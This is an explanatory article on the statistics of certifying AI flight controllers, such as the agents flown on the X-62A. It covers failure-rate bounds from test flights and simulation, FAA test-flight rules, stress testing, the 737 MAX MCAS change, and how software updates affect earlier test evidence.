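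Standards reflect the same disagreement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a critical reply, quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The general industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

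Littlewood and Strigini rejected both reactions. Anyone who prefers one set of development practices to another presumably thinks it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probabilities. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other writers often credited them with one. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the budget.

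By 2011, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini thought that when a test runs for billions of cases, the main source of doubt becomes the equipment that generates the cases and the program that decides whether each result was correct.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, give a more constructive reply for systems with two different channels. They extend an approach in which engineers make one channel very reliable and the other simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose tests show that the reliable channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1-in-100 chance that the simple channel contains any fault. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most one in a million, even if the two channels don't fail independently. The 1-in-100 figure is now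 the difficult part to justify, because it is a judgement about the design and can't come from counting flights.

The strongest evidence for existing practice is its record in service. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 paper for the finding that no commercial aircraft crash had been attributed to a failure in software developed under the DO-178 standard. That record is impressive, but it became available only after the aircraft had been certified and had carried passengers for years. It also concerns conventional software, so it doesn't automatically apply to a neural network.

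### A 2026 proposal to certify networks by sampling

Levy and Perl propose numerical failure limits for AI regulation. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the network stays within the limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

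RoMA starts from one input, such as a camera image, and makes many slightly altered copies of it. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far that average could be from the true value.

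RoMA's appeal is its speed. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, it came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while an exact calculation took hours. In their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, Levy and Perl use a target of one failure in a billion hours. They describe the example as a proof of concept. It doesn't certify a real system, and they don't report a sample size for it.

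Hoeffding's inequality gives that number. For 99% confidence and a margin of error t, it requires about 2.3/t² independent inputs. A margin of 1 in 1,000 takes 2.3 million inputs, which is feasible with ordinary computing resources. A margin of 1 in a billion takes 2.3 billion billion inputs. At a million inputs a second, that is about 73,000 years, not counting the altered copies that RoMA makes of each input.

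Simple pass-or-fail counting would need far fewer trials. At 99% confidence, 4.6 billion random trials without an error are enough to rule out an error rate of one in a billion or higher, and they would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's limits are very conservative.

The target for RoMA also mixes two units, because the method measures errors per altered input while the aviation limit is per hour. A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion hours means about one in 36 trillion decisions, if any single error counts as a failure. Showing that rate through an error-free run would take around 170 trillion trials, or about five years at a million a second. Many computers working together could run that many, but the result would describe only the inputs that the test program generates. The simulation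 gap (the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and in real flight) could easily outweigh a one-in-a-billion error rate.

Assuming a normal curve is a bigger weakness for rare failures. On that curve, a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of 1,000 scores will usually contain only one or two values more than three standard deviations above it. A test can therefore confirm that the middle of the curve fits, but the certificate depends on a part of the curve with no data. Agreement to within 1% doesn't help much either, because if 1% means one percentage point, the possible error is ten million times the target.

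Levy and Perl acknowledge related limits. Random sampling can miss a small region of inputs in which the network fails badly, and the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the range that the authority chose. The tools are also designed for networks that pick from a list of answers. They might suit one that recognises targets or selects a manoeuvre, but a network that outputs continuous stick movements has no "wrong answer" to score. For the right kind of network, the method could support a claim of around one error in 1,000 inputs, but nothing close to one in a billion hours.

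### How regulators use flight hours

Aviation regulators require a set number of flying hours, but far fewer than 3 billion. Under US rule 14 CFR 21.35, the test programme for most new aircraft types must include at least 150 hours of function and reliability flying. The minimum rises to 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same minimums for Britain, with exceptions for gliders, balloons and light aeroplanes.

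If no failures occur, 150 hours of flight rule out only failure rates above about one in 50 hours, and 300 hours rule out only rates above about one in 100. But the rule has a more modest purpose. According to training material from ARSA (2025), a US trade association for aircraft repair stations, the tests should give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. They can catch faults that appear in ordinary use.

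European guidance asks for much of the test flying to be done on a single aircraft very close to the final design, operated as though it were already in service, according to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2023). The eCFR rule *Aircraft proving tests* then requires US airlines to fly at least 100 hours of their own when they introduce an aircraft type not yet proven in that kind of operation. The evidence for the one-in-a-billion limit has to come from elsewhere, mainly analysis, backups and disciplined development.

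Small drones are an exception, because the FAA lets flight testing provide most of the safety evidence. It does this through its durability-and-reliability route, which applies to low-risk uncrewed aircraft. FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) uses this route for Amazon's MK27-2, an 89-pound delivery drone that flies no higher than 400 feet. During the formal tests, no failure may cause the drone to crash, go out of control, leave its permitted area or make an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. Once a drone has started these tests, the company must report all of that drone's flights, including any that go badly.

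One commenter asked the FAA what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the agency replied that no percentage would be. A drone industry group asked for a way to fix a fault without automatically restarting the count. The FAA didn't include this in the criteria and left the details to the test method it would agree on with the applicant.

The agency also declined to require DO-178C for the drone's software. It preferred testing the whole aircraft to examining how developers wrote each part, and considered such testing enough for a low-risk machine. A learned controller might seem well suited to this route, since the test doesn't require anyone to explain the code.

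The FAA's final criteria base the number of hours on the operating environment that the applicant describes. A drone that sprays crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. The FAA first planned to use the maximum population density below the drone, but decided that this was too crude because a drone in a crowded city may follow an empty green strip, while an industrial area with few residents can be full of workers during the day. The criteria give no figures, and the FAA settles the number of hours with each applicant.

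An industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), calls for at least three drones, all in the same fixed configuration, and excludes any whose kinetic energy exceeds 25,000 foot-pounds. It also calls for at least three flights at each of several extremes, including the highest and lowest temperatures, the longest radio range and 5% over the maximum take-off weight. Three clean flights at one extreme rule out only failure rates above 63% in that condition. Flights at the extremes can expose a gross weakness, such as a battery that fails in the cold, but any claim about reliability has to rest on the total hours flown.

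Relying on test flights works for drones because their crashes do limited harm. If a regulator accepted any rate below one crash in 1,000 hours, flying three drones for 1,000 hours each without a crash would be enough to show it. The limit for an airliner is a million times lower.

### A fighter as the yardstick

The rate at which air forces lose crewed fighters is a fairer comparison for the X-62A than the civil limit. That rate varies by aircraft type and year, but two aircraft per 100,000 flight hours is a reasonable round figure for illustration. Showing at 95% confidence that a learned controller does no worse would take about 150,000 flight hours without losing an aircraft.

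If the 21 X-62A flights had averaged an hour and a half each, they would have totaled about 32 hours. With no losses and the same software throughout, that many hours would rule out only loss rates above roughly one aircraft in ten hours, nearly 5,000 times the fighter rate.

A test programme of ten jets, each flying 300 hours a year, would need 50 years to reach 150,000 hours. The planned fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft could do so in nine months if each flew 200 hours a year. If its loss rate were no better than that of fighters, the fleet would lose about three aircraft in that time.

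## What test flights and simulations sample

The 13% bound for 21 clean flights depends on each flight being a random draw from the flying that the software will do later. Test flights aren't random draws, because engineers choose the conditions, order the manoeuvres by risk and stop when something looks wrong.

The X-62A's dogfights tested the AI agent under limited conditions. According to Shield AI, the team built up to nose-to-nose passes in steps and would stop if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Pods on both jets also sent the crewed F-16's position and motion to the agent over a data link, information an enemy would not share. Valpiani told reporters that the team wanted to isolate variables and then widen the tests slowly, The War Zone reported. That is good test practice, but it means the flights provide little evidence about low-altitude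 fights or an opponent who hides. In July 2026 Valpiani, by then a programme manager at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in a real war, according to DARPA (2026).

Suppose a team flies 100 test points without a failure, 90 in easy conditions and ten in hard ones. The ten hard points rule out only failure rates above 26% in hard conditions. If half of all service flying is in hard conditions, the overall failure rate could still be 13%, although the usual calculation for 100 points without a failure gives an upper limit of 3%.

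Test points can also be harder than ordinary use. In September 2024, engineers flew a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, with a human pilot at the controls. It passed all 14 test points, including attempts by the pilot to break its limits, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Treating those points as random draws from ordinary use would give an upper bound of 19% on the failure rate per test point, but few pilots in service would try to break the limits. Converting a test record into a service failure rate requires knowing how often each condition will come up in service.

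### Why 100 test points can be worth 11

Test points in the same flight share the weather, the aircraft, the crew and usually the software. If a sensor is badly calibrated that morning, it affects all of them. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of clustering. If each flight holds m test points, n test points are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two test points in the same flight. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

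The table uses Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's 2025 missile-evasion campaign on the X-62A, as an example. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points, and Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights. One hundred test points over six flights is about 17 per flight. Nobody has published ρ, so the table shows results for several values. It counts a breach of a safety limit as a failure and assumes, for illustration, that none occurred.

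| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent test points | 95% upper bound per test point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 24 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 23% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Putting the reduced number into the usual bound is a conservative approximation. When ρ is 0.5, a fuller model, in which the chance of failure varies from flight to flight, gives a bound of about 14% instead of 23%. That is still nearly five times the bound for independent test points.

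Spreading the test points over more flights provides more information. At the same correlation of 0.5, 100 test points over 50 flights are worth about 67 independent ones. But 50 flights of one aircraft over one desert range in one autumn have a lot in common, and the formula only corrects for what test points share within a flight. Have Remy also flew at least five different agents. If the test points were divided equally, each agent had only about 20.

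### Covering the operational design domain

A test team can instead try to cover the operational design domain, the software's declared conditions of use. The team lists the factors that matter, such as altitude, speed, load, sensor faults and opponent behaviour, divides each into levels, and picks combinations to fly.

The number of combinations soon exceeds what any flight-test program can cover. Five factors with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and trying each one once would take 184 flights at 17 test points per flight. Adding wind, approach angle and data-link delay, also at five levels each, raises the total to 390,625 combinations and about 23,000 flights. One clean attempt at a combination is also very weak evidence that its failure rate is low. Ruling out a 1-in-100 failure rate separately in each of the original 3,125 combinations would take 299 clean attempts at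 each, or about 934,000 test points.

Designed experiments recover some of this by using each test point to cover several combinations of settings. With five factors at five levels each, there are 250 possible pairs of settings, such as "lowest speed with heaviest load". Each test point contains ten pairs, and a well-chosen set of 25 test points, which fits into two flights, includes every pair exactly once. Covering every combination of three settings takes 125 test points, or eight flights.

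The 25-point plan contains a fifth of the three-way combinations. If the controller fails only when the aircraft is slow and heavy and its airspeed reading is frozen, the plan has a four-in-five chance of missing the failure.

Another type of design measures how much each factor matters. With a high and a low setting for each of the five factors, 16 test points are enough to estimate the effect of each factor, and the interaction between each pair, on a measure such as tracking error. This assumes that more complicated interactions are small and that the measure changes smoothly between the low and high settings. Engineers have good physical reasons to expect an aircraft's lift to change smoothly over most of its operating range, but weaker reasons to expect this of a neural network's commands.

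Statisticians also prefer to run test points in random order, so that a change in the weather isn't mistaken for the effect of a factor being tested. But safety requires flying the lowest-risk points first. A reasonable compromise is to randomise the order within each level of risk. Even then, a designed experiment shows where the controller is weak but doesn't give its failure rate in service.

### Training in simulation and checking in flight

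A simulator can run all 3,125 combinations many times, so developers do most of their training and testing in simulation. The value of those runs depends on the simulation gap, which developers try to narrow in several steps.

Developers begin by fitting the simulator to a real aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses an X-62A model that combines many simple models, each fitted to flight-test data at a different flight condition. The simulator has to match the aircraft's delays as well as its aerodynamics. For *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training system for small drones, developers measured motor response on a test stand, then found the communication delay by lining up the real and simulated responses to a sudden command.

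No fitted model is exact, so developers usually vary the simulator's physics at random during training, which they call domain randomisation. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other, varies thrust by up to 10% either way and the response to turn commands by up to 30%. It also varies the delay before thrust responds by up to 30% around a nominal 45 milliseconds, so the network has to cope with delays from about 32 to 59 milliseconds. A network that flies well across all these variations is more likely to fly well in reality, but randomisation only protects against errors in the properties that developers thought to vary.

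In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the next step, engineers run the controller on the real flight computer, with its real connections, while a simulator simulates the flight. This exposes faults in timing and data formats that a pure simulation can miss. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but the aircraft in the paper's earlier flight tests supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second. A bench test with the real data link could have revealed this mismatch before takeoff.

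Flights can then test the simulator's predictions. They are most informative when the team writes down the predictions and the acceptable error before takeoff. Repeating an identical flight mostly measures random variation in the air and the pilot's inputs, so a team learns more by flying where the model's predictions are least certain. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) automates the choice of manoeuvres. In a desktop simulation of an F-16, each sortie starts with three standard manoeuvres, and a planner then picks seven more, one at a time, to reduce the uncertainty in a model of how the aircraft pitches.

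When a flight goes wrong, a team also has to find out which part of the simulation was at fault. The interception team's early failures could have come from the controller or from the system that tracked the target. To take tracking out of the test, the team replaced the target with a virtual one at a known position. The controller could then intercept it, and the team flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one.

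Those flights also showed what the controller did after reaching the target, which the simulator had left out. Engagements in training ended at that point, so the network had never trained on what happens afterwards. In the air, the aircraft flew on, and the controller sometimes manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view. On a crewed aircraft, or near other traffic, such an untrained manoeuvre could be the most dangerous part of the flight.

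The last step is to correct the simulator or the training and fly again. If engineers adjust the simulator until it reproduces a set of flights, its agreement with those flights is no longer evidence that it will predict later ones. They need to keep some flights out of the fitting and use them only to check its predictions.

### What ACE and Have Remy found

The public accounts of ACE confirm a gap between simulation and flight but don't measure it. DARPA mentioned "some differences" early on, but Valpiani told reporters that even with nearly ideal data about the opponent there were "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments".

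Shield AI gives the clearest example of the gap between simulation and flight. During early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in on its target too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately in the next tests, but it gives no figures. It had also set performance standards for deciding when an agent was ready to fly, including a kill rate above 90% when the agent started on the offensive. Nobody has published the same rate measured in flight, which would be a simple way to gauge the gap.

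Have Remy was designed to test the move from simulation to flight directly. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them on simplified, randomised missile attacks. The best agents advanced through increasingly realistic simulators. In the last simulator, Test Pilot School students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. On the real flights, the crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent respond to a simulated missile.

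The participants told Aerospace America that the agents had made the transition from simulation to flight successfully. The agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats. An odd manoeuvre like this isn't necessarily evidence of a gap between simulation and flight, because the agent may have done the same thing in the simulator.

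The published results do not show how closely the flights matched the simulations. Lockheed Martin says the students gave feedback on new monitoring software that compares an agent's flying with its simulated performance, but the company has released no measurements from that software. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g and stayed above minimum speeds without needing the pilot to intervene. According to Aerospace America, however, a run could end with the agent dodging the missile, the missile hitting, or the agent exceeding its safety parameters. Neither account says how many runs ended because the agent exceeded those parameters.

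The selection process is another reason to want those numbers. Choosing the agent with the highest simulated score from dozens favours agents that happen to benefit from the simulator's errors. The chosen agent will therefore probably perform somewhat worse in flight than in simulation, even if the simulator is right on average.

### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find failures in a good controller. Suppose a sensor drops out in one encounter in 10,000, and the controller then loses the aircraft one time in five. If the controller never fails otherwise, the loss rate is 2 in 100,000 encounters. A thousand random simulations would probably contain no dropouts.

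Importance sampling makes the dangerous condition common and then corrects for having done so. The team forces a dropout in half of its 1,000 simulations, which gives about 500 dropouts and 100 losses. Each loss then counts for much less than one, according to a weight:

weight = real probability of the condition / probability used in the test = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated loss rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. The typical error is around 10% of the estimate. Random simulation would need more than 5 million runs to be as accurate.

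The estimate depends on how well the team knows what causes failures. Suppose an unusual turn by the opponent also destroys the aircraft, once in 10,000 ordinary encounters. The 500 simulations without a dropout have a 95% chance of missing it, and the estimated loss rate would then be six times too low. The estimate also depends on the assumed dropout rate. If sensors actually fail once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate is about ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

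Importance sampling is harder to apply to flight, because a failure may require a particular sequence of gusts, faults and opponent moves over many seconds. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, make the disturbances depend on the system's state at each moment and adjust them as the search proceeds. On four test systems, this gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and earlier versions of importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error guarantee for a limited number of samples, which matters when a few heavily weighted failures dominate the result.

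Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail and doesn't estimate how often the system fails. A second learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as the wind or the other pilot's choices. It receives a reward for causing a failure, a penalty that grows with how far it was from causing one, and a penalty for using improbable disturbances. This last penalty keeps it from finding only absurd cases, such as another aircraft swerving into a collision that nobody could avoid.

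In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first alert. In one of these, a pilot who had been told to climb was already below the other aircraft when the climb began.

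The 18% can't be read as a collision rate, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the search was trying to make them worse. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated about 75 million encounters with a later version, the near-collision rate was about 3.6 in 10,000. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. It varied only how the pilots flew. The pilots always obeyed alerts after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a bad reading. The method is still very useful to a development team because it produces specific failures to fix.

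### What a million simulated flights can bound

A million simulated flights without losing an aircraft give a 95% upper bound of 3 losses per million flights in the simulator. According to *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), applying such a bound to a real machine assumes that the simulator exactly represents the real dynamics, which it never does. The paper shows how to widen the bound for a specified gap between the simulated and real dynamics.

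The simplest version is an addition. Suppose that in a fraction δ of flights the simulator shows a safe outcome when the real aircraft would be lost. Then

real loss rate ≤ simulated loss rate + δ

If δ could be as high as 1%, the million simulations support a bound of 1.0003%. Another billion simulations would remove only the 0.0003.

Measuring δ requires real flights. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) draws N conditions at random, runs each one in the simulator and on the real system, and records the largest difference between the two. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that a new condition drawn in the same way shows a larger difference is at most ε.

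Suppose a team applies this to whole flights and makes 100 matched comparisons, in which the simulated and real heights never differ by more than 80 feet. In a million further simulations, the aircraft always stays more than 80 feet above its altitude floor. At 95% confidence, ε is 2.95%, so the real aircraft could still drop below the floor on about 3% of flights. The team would get the same bound without a simulator from 100 real flights that all stayed above the floor.

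The comparisons can still be useful. The 2022 paper measures the gap over starting states and commands, so its result describes the simulator and can be reused for any controller that gives commands like those sampled. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the gap vary with the state and the command, so a controller needs a wide safety margin only where the simulator is inaccurate.

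Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without counting their runs as evidence. For each possible failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the result of each real trial. A bank of simulators helps set the stake λ. After each trial, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If μ is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, so reaching 20 rules that rate out. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wider range of possible rates, but they don't make the result invalid. In the paper's experiments, the ranges were about 52% narrower than those from other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

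That improvement is impossible when no flight fails. Even at the largest allowed stake, each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ), so n successes rule out a failure rate of μ only when (1 − μ)ⁿ is 0.05 or less. The ordinary upper bound comes from the same condition, so even with perfect simulators, 21 flights without a failure would leave an upper bound of 13% on the failure rate.

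## What a software change does to earlier test evidence

The 13% bound for 21 clean flights holds only if every flight used the same software. On the strictest view, a changed program is a new program, so its count of safe flights restarts at zero. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to this view, accepting a record of past use only from an identical system under identical conditions (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*).

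### Restarting the count

Restarting the count of safe flights after each software change leaves little evidence about the new version at first. If failure means a forced takeover, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate per flight, at 95% confidence, is 95% after one safe flight, about 45% after five, and about 26% after ten. If the X-62A's 21 flights had been split evenly among seven versions, the bound for the newest would be 63%. A team that can update an agent and refly it within hours, as the Air Force Research Laboratory described, may never fly any version more than a few times.

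The pooled count still supports a weaker claim. If the version on flight i has a failure rate of pᵢ, the chance that all 21 flights go well is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₁). This product is never larger than (1 − p̄)²¹, where p̄ is the average of the 21 rates, so 21 clean flights put an upper bound of 13% on that average. The average can be low even when one version is very bad. For example, twenty flights by flawless versions and one by a version that fails nine times in ten give an average of 4.3%. The average also excludes the next version, which is the one the team wants to fly.

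Restarting the test count at zero can be too lenient when the software change follows a failure, even though it gives no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed this in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, which grew out of discussions about nuclear reactor shutdown software. The goal was 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 demands in a row without a failure.

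If the software fails partway through and engineers fix the fault, the strict rule is to test the repaired version on the same 4,602 demands. But an early failure is evidence against the design, and perhaps against the people who wrote it, and restarting the test ignores that evidence. If engineers can repeat the test without limit, the software will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything.

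Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, the failure stays in the record. If the software fails on the first demand, the repaired version must handle 6,634 more without a failure. If it fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must handle 5,635 more, and if it fails on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more. The same reasoning applies to flights. Showing a takeover rate below 1 in 10 takes 29 flights without a takeover, or 46 flights that include one. After a takeover on flight 5, the team would need 41 more clean flights instead of 29. After one on flight 25, it would need 21.

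This rule ignores the possibility that the repair adds a new fault, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. Ignoring it may be reasonable for a small code fix, but retraining a network to correct one bad manoeuvre can make others worse.

Salako and colleagues have some sympathy with the complaint that the strict rule is too harsh. After a small change, the earlier flights are no longer samples of the same process, but they are still relevant, because small changes rarely ruin reliability. It is hard to judge how much less relevant they have become. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that this would require a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and that none existed.

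### Which part changed

Without such a measure, engineers can at least ask which part of the system changed and what that part can affect.

| What changed | What the change can affect | Earlier evidence most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Code around the network | The network's inputs, the timing and delivery of its commands | Tests of the network alone, if its inputs and timing stay the same |
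| Training data or reward | Nothing until the next training run, then possibly every command | Tests of the aircraft, the interface and the safety trips |
| Weights | Possibly every command | Tests of the aircraft, the interface and the safety trips |
| Aircraft model in the simulator | All simulated results and, after retraining, the weights | Real flights, as long as the weights stay the same |
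| Safety limits | Which situations the controller can get into, and when it loses control of the aircraft | Flights that touched neither the old limits nor the new ones |

A change to the code around the network can cause serious harm even if the network's weights stay the same. If a new interface supplies airspeed in metres per second to a network trained on knots, the network will behave as though the aircraft were flying at about half its real speed.

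On the X-62A, "aircraft model" can also mean the onboard model that lets the jet imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory names the MQ-20, an uncrewed jet, as one it can imitate. Changing this model changes how the X-62A responds to commands, so even an agent with the same weights would in effect be flying a different aircraft.

A change to the safety limits is easier to reason about. Suppose engineers lower the altitude floor from 10,000 to 5,000 feet. A past flight that never came near 10,000 feet would have gone the same way under either floor, so it still counts as evidence. But the controller can now fly between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, where it has no flight record, and the old flights don't show how often it will go there.

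### Lines changed and the 737 MAX

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how a change affects earlier test evidence, although it is of some use for code that people write by hand. Ladkin reported that good practice in the early 2000s left fewer than one fault per 1,000 lines of delivered software, and that the best project he knew of left about one per 25,000. In 100,000 lines of new code, the first rate would mean fewer than 100 faults and the second about four. These figures give only a rough sense of scale for the X-62A, because its count was of changes rather than new lines.

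Retraining may add nothing to the count. Training usually starts from random weights, so running the same program again with a different random start will produce a different network. Changing one number in the reward, such as the penalty for flying low, is a one-line edit that could alter the aircraft's behaviour in every fight.

A small edit can also change conventional software dangerously. Boeing designed MCAS, a software function on the 737 MAX, to push the nose down in certain steep, high-speed turns by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The original design acted only when both the g-force and the angle at which the wing met the air were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the aircraft also needed help near a stall. G-forces are not high in a slow stall, so engineers removed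 the g-force condition. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

After the change, a single faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS, and the function could act again each time the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

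Evidence about the weaker version of MCAS was of little use for the stronger one. Raising a limit and dropping a condition were small edits to ordinary software, whose rules any engineer on the project could read. The danger came from MCAS's connections to a sensor that could fail and to pilots who had to work out what was happening. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause it or the other cockpit alerts that the reading would set off.

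### Change impact analysis and regression testing

Avionics engineers use change impact analysis to avoid this kind of mistake. They trace outwards from the edited code to find the requirements it serves, the other modules that use its outputs, and any effect on timing or memory. They then review and retest everything the trace reaches. Regression testing reruns older tests to check that the rest of the software works as before.

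The routine lets evidence carry over because it gives engineers a reason to think that most of the program hasn't changed. If a new fuel display runs on its own computer and sends nothing to the control laws, the old tests of the control laws still apply. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation for the same purpose. They note that manufacturers in other branches of engineering build trust through a series of small redesigns, each with a long record in service before the next. For software, that works only if the interactions between parts are simple and well understood.

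A retrained network has no such separation. Each command can depend on the whole hidden layer, retraining can change every weight, and engineers can't trace a safety requirement to particular weights. Engineers doing an impact analysis of the new network would therefore have to conclude that the change could affect every requirement.

A regression test that requires an exact stick position will fail for almost any retrained network, even a better one. Engineers can instead check outcomes, such as whether the aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, but a pass covers only the scenario they ran. With conventional code, a test at 300 knots is decent evidence of how the software will behave at 310 if the same unchanged lines handle both speeds. A network may also behave similarly at both speeds, but engineers can't confirm that by reading its code.

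Teams can still build useful substitutes, such as a fixed suite of simulated scenarios that every version must fly. A new version can improve the total score and still fail scenarios that the old one passed. For example, if the old version stays above the altitude floor in 990 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one in 992, the new version may have fixed all ten old failures and added eight others. Engineers need to compare the results scenario by scenario and investigate every one that used to pass and now fails. They also need to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers, because a team that picks each version for its score on a known suite will end up with a controller fitted to those scenarios.

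Engineers can also feed the measurements recorded on earlier flights to both the old and new policies and look for commands that differ. If the new policy would have given the same command as the old one at every moment of 21 clean flights, those flights would have gone the same way with the new policy. The whole record, including the 13% bound, would then apply to the new policy, provided nobody had used the recordings to train or choose it.

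This could work for a policy that picks from a short list of options, such as which opponent to attack. But a network that outputs stick and throttle positions will differ at least slightly from its predecessor in almost every state. Engineers then have to set a tolerance and argue that smaller differences don't matter, which is difficult because they build up. A slightly stronger pull on the stick soon puts the aircraft somewhere else, and after that the recorded states aren't the ones the new policy would meet. Running both policies in a simulator, with the same starting positions and gusts, reaches those new states, but the results are subject to the simulation gap.

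A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. At 50 commands a second, a 90-minute flight contains 270,000 states, so two policies that agree on 99.99% of states would disagree about 27 times.

### When a change is good news

Restarting the count also fails to account for the fact that most changes repair faults found in testing and usually make the software better. The National Research Council (2015) describes this cycle of "test, analyze, and fix" in *Reliability Growth*, its study of defence systems. When the X-62A's pilots complained that an agent closed in too fast and engineers retrained it, the new version was probably safer than the old one, although it had not yet flown.

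Reliability growth models try to give credit for such repairs. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), the manual for a statistics program, describes one that appeared in a US military handbook in 1981. The Crow-AMSAA model assumes that the expected number of failures follows a power of the testing time. In the notation of NIST's *NHPP power law*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, with t counted here in flights:

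expected failures by flight t = a tᵇ

current failure rate = a b tᵇ⁻¹

If b is 1, the rate is constant and the repairs are not lowering it. If b is below 1, the rate is falling, and a smaller b means faster improvement.

Suppose a team counts a failure each time a flight reveals a new fault that makes the controller breach a safety limit. It has found 8 faults by flight 10 and 11 by flight 21. Dividing one total by the other removes a and leaves

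b = ln(11/8) / ln(21/10) ≈ 0.429

The current rate is b times the average rate so far, or 0.429 × 11/21 ≈ 0.22 new faults per flight. That is less than half the average of 0.52, so under the model, the team's repairs have substantially lowered the fault rate.

On the same curve, the rest of the improvement would come slowly. With b at about 0.43, halving the rate takes 3.4 times as many flights. The rate would reach 1 in 100 at around flight 4,900, after the team had found more than 100 faults.

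Eleven faults are very little data for fitting a curve. If the repairs had no effect and faults kept appearing at a constant rate, there would still be about a 9% chance of at least 8 of the 11 falling within the first ten flights. The three faults in the last 11 flights, taken alone, are consistent with any rate from about 0.06 to 0.8 per flight.

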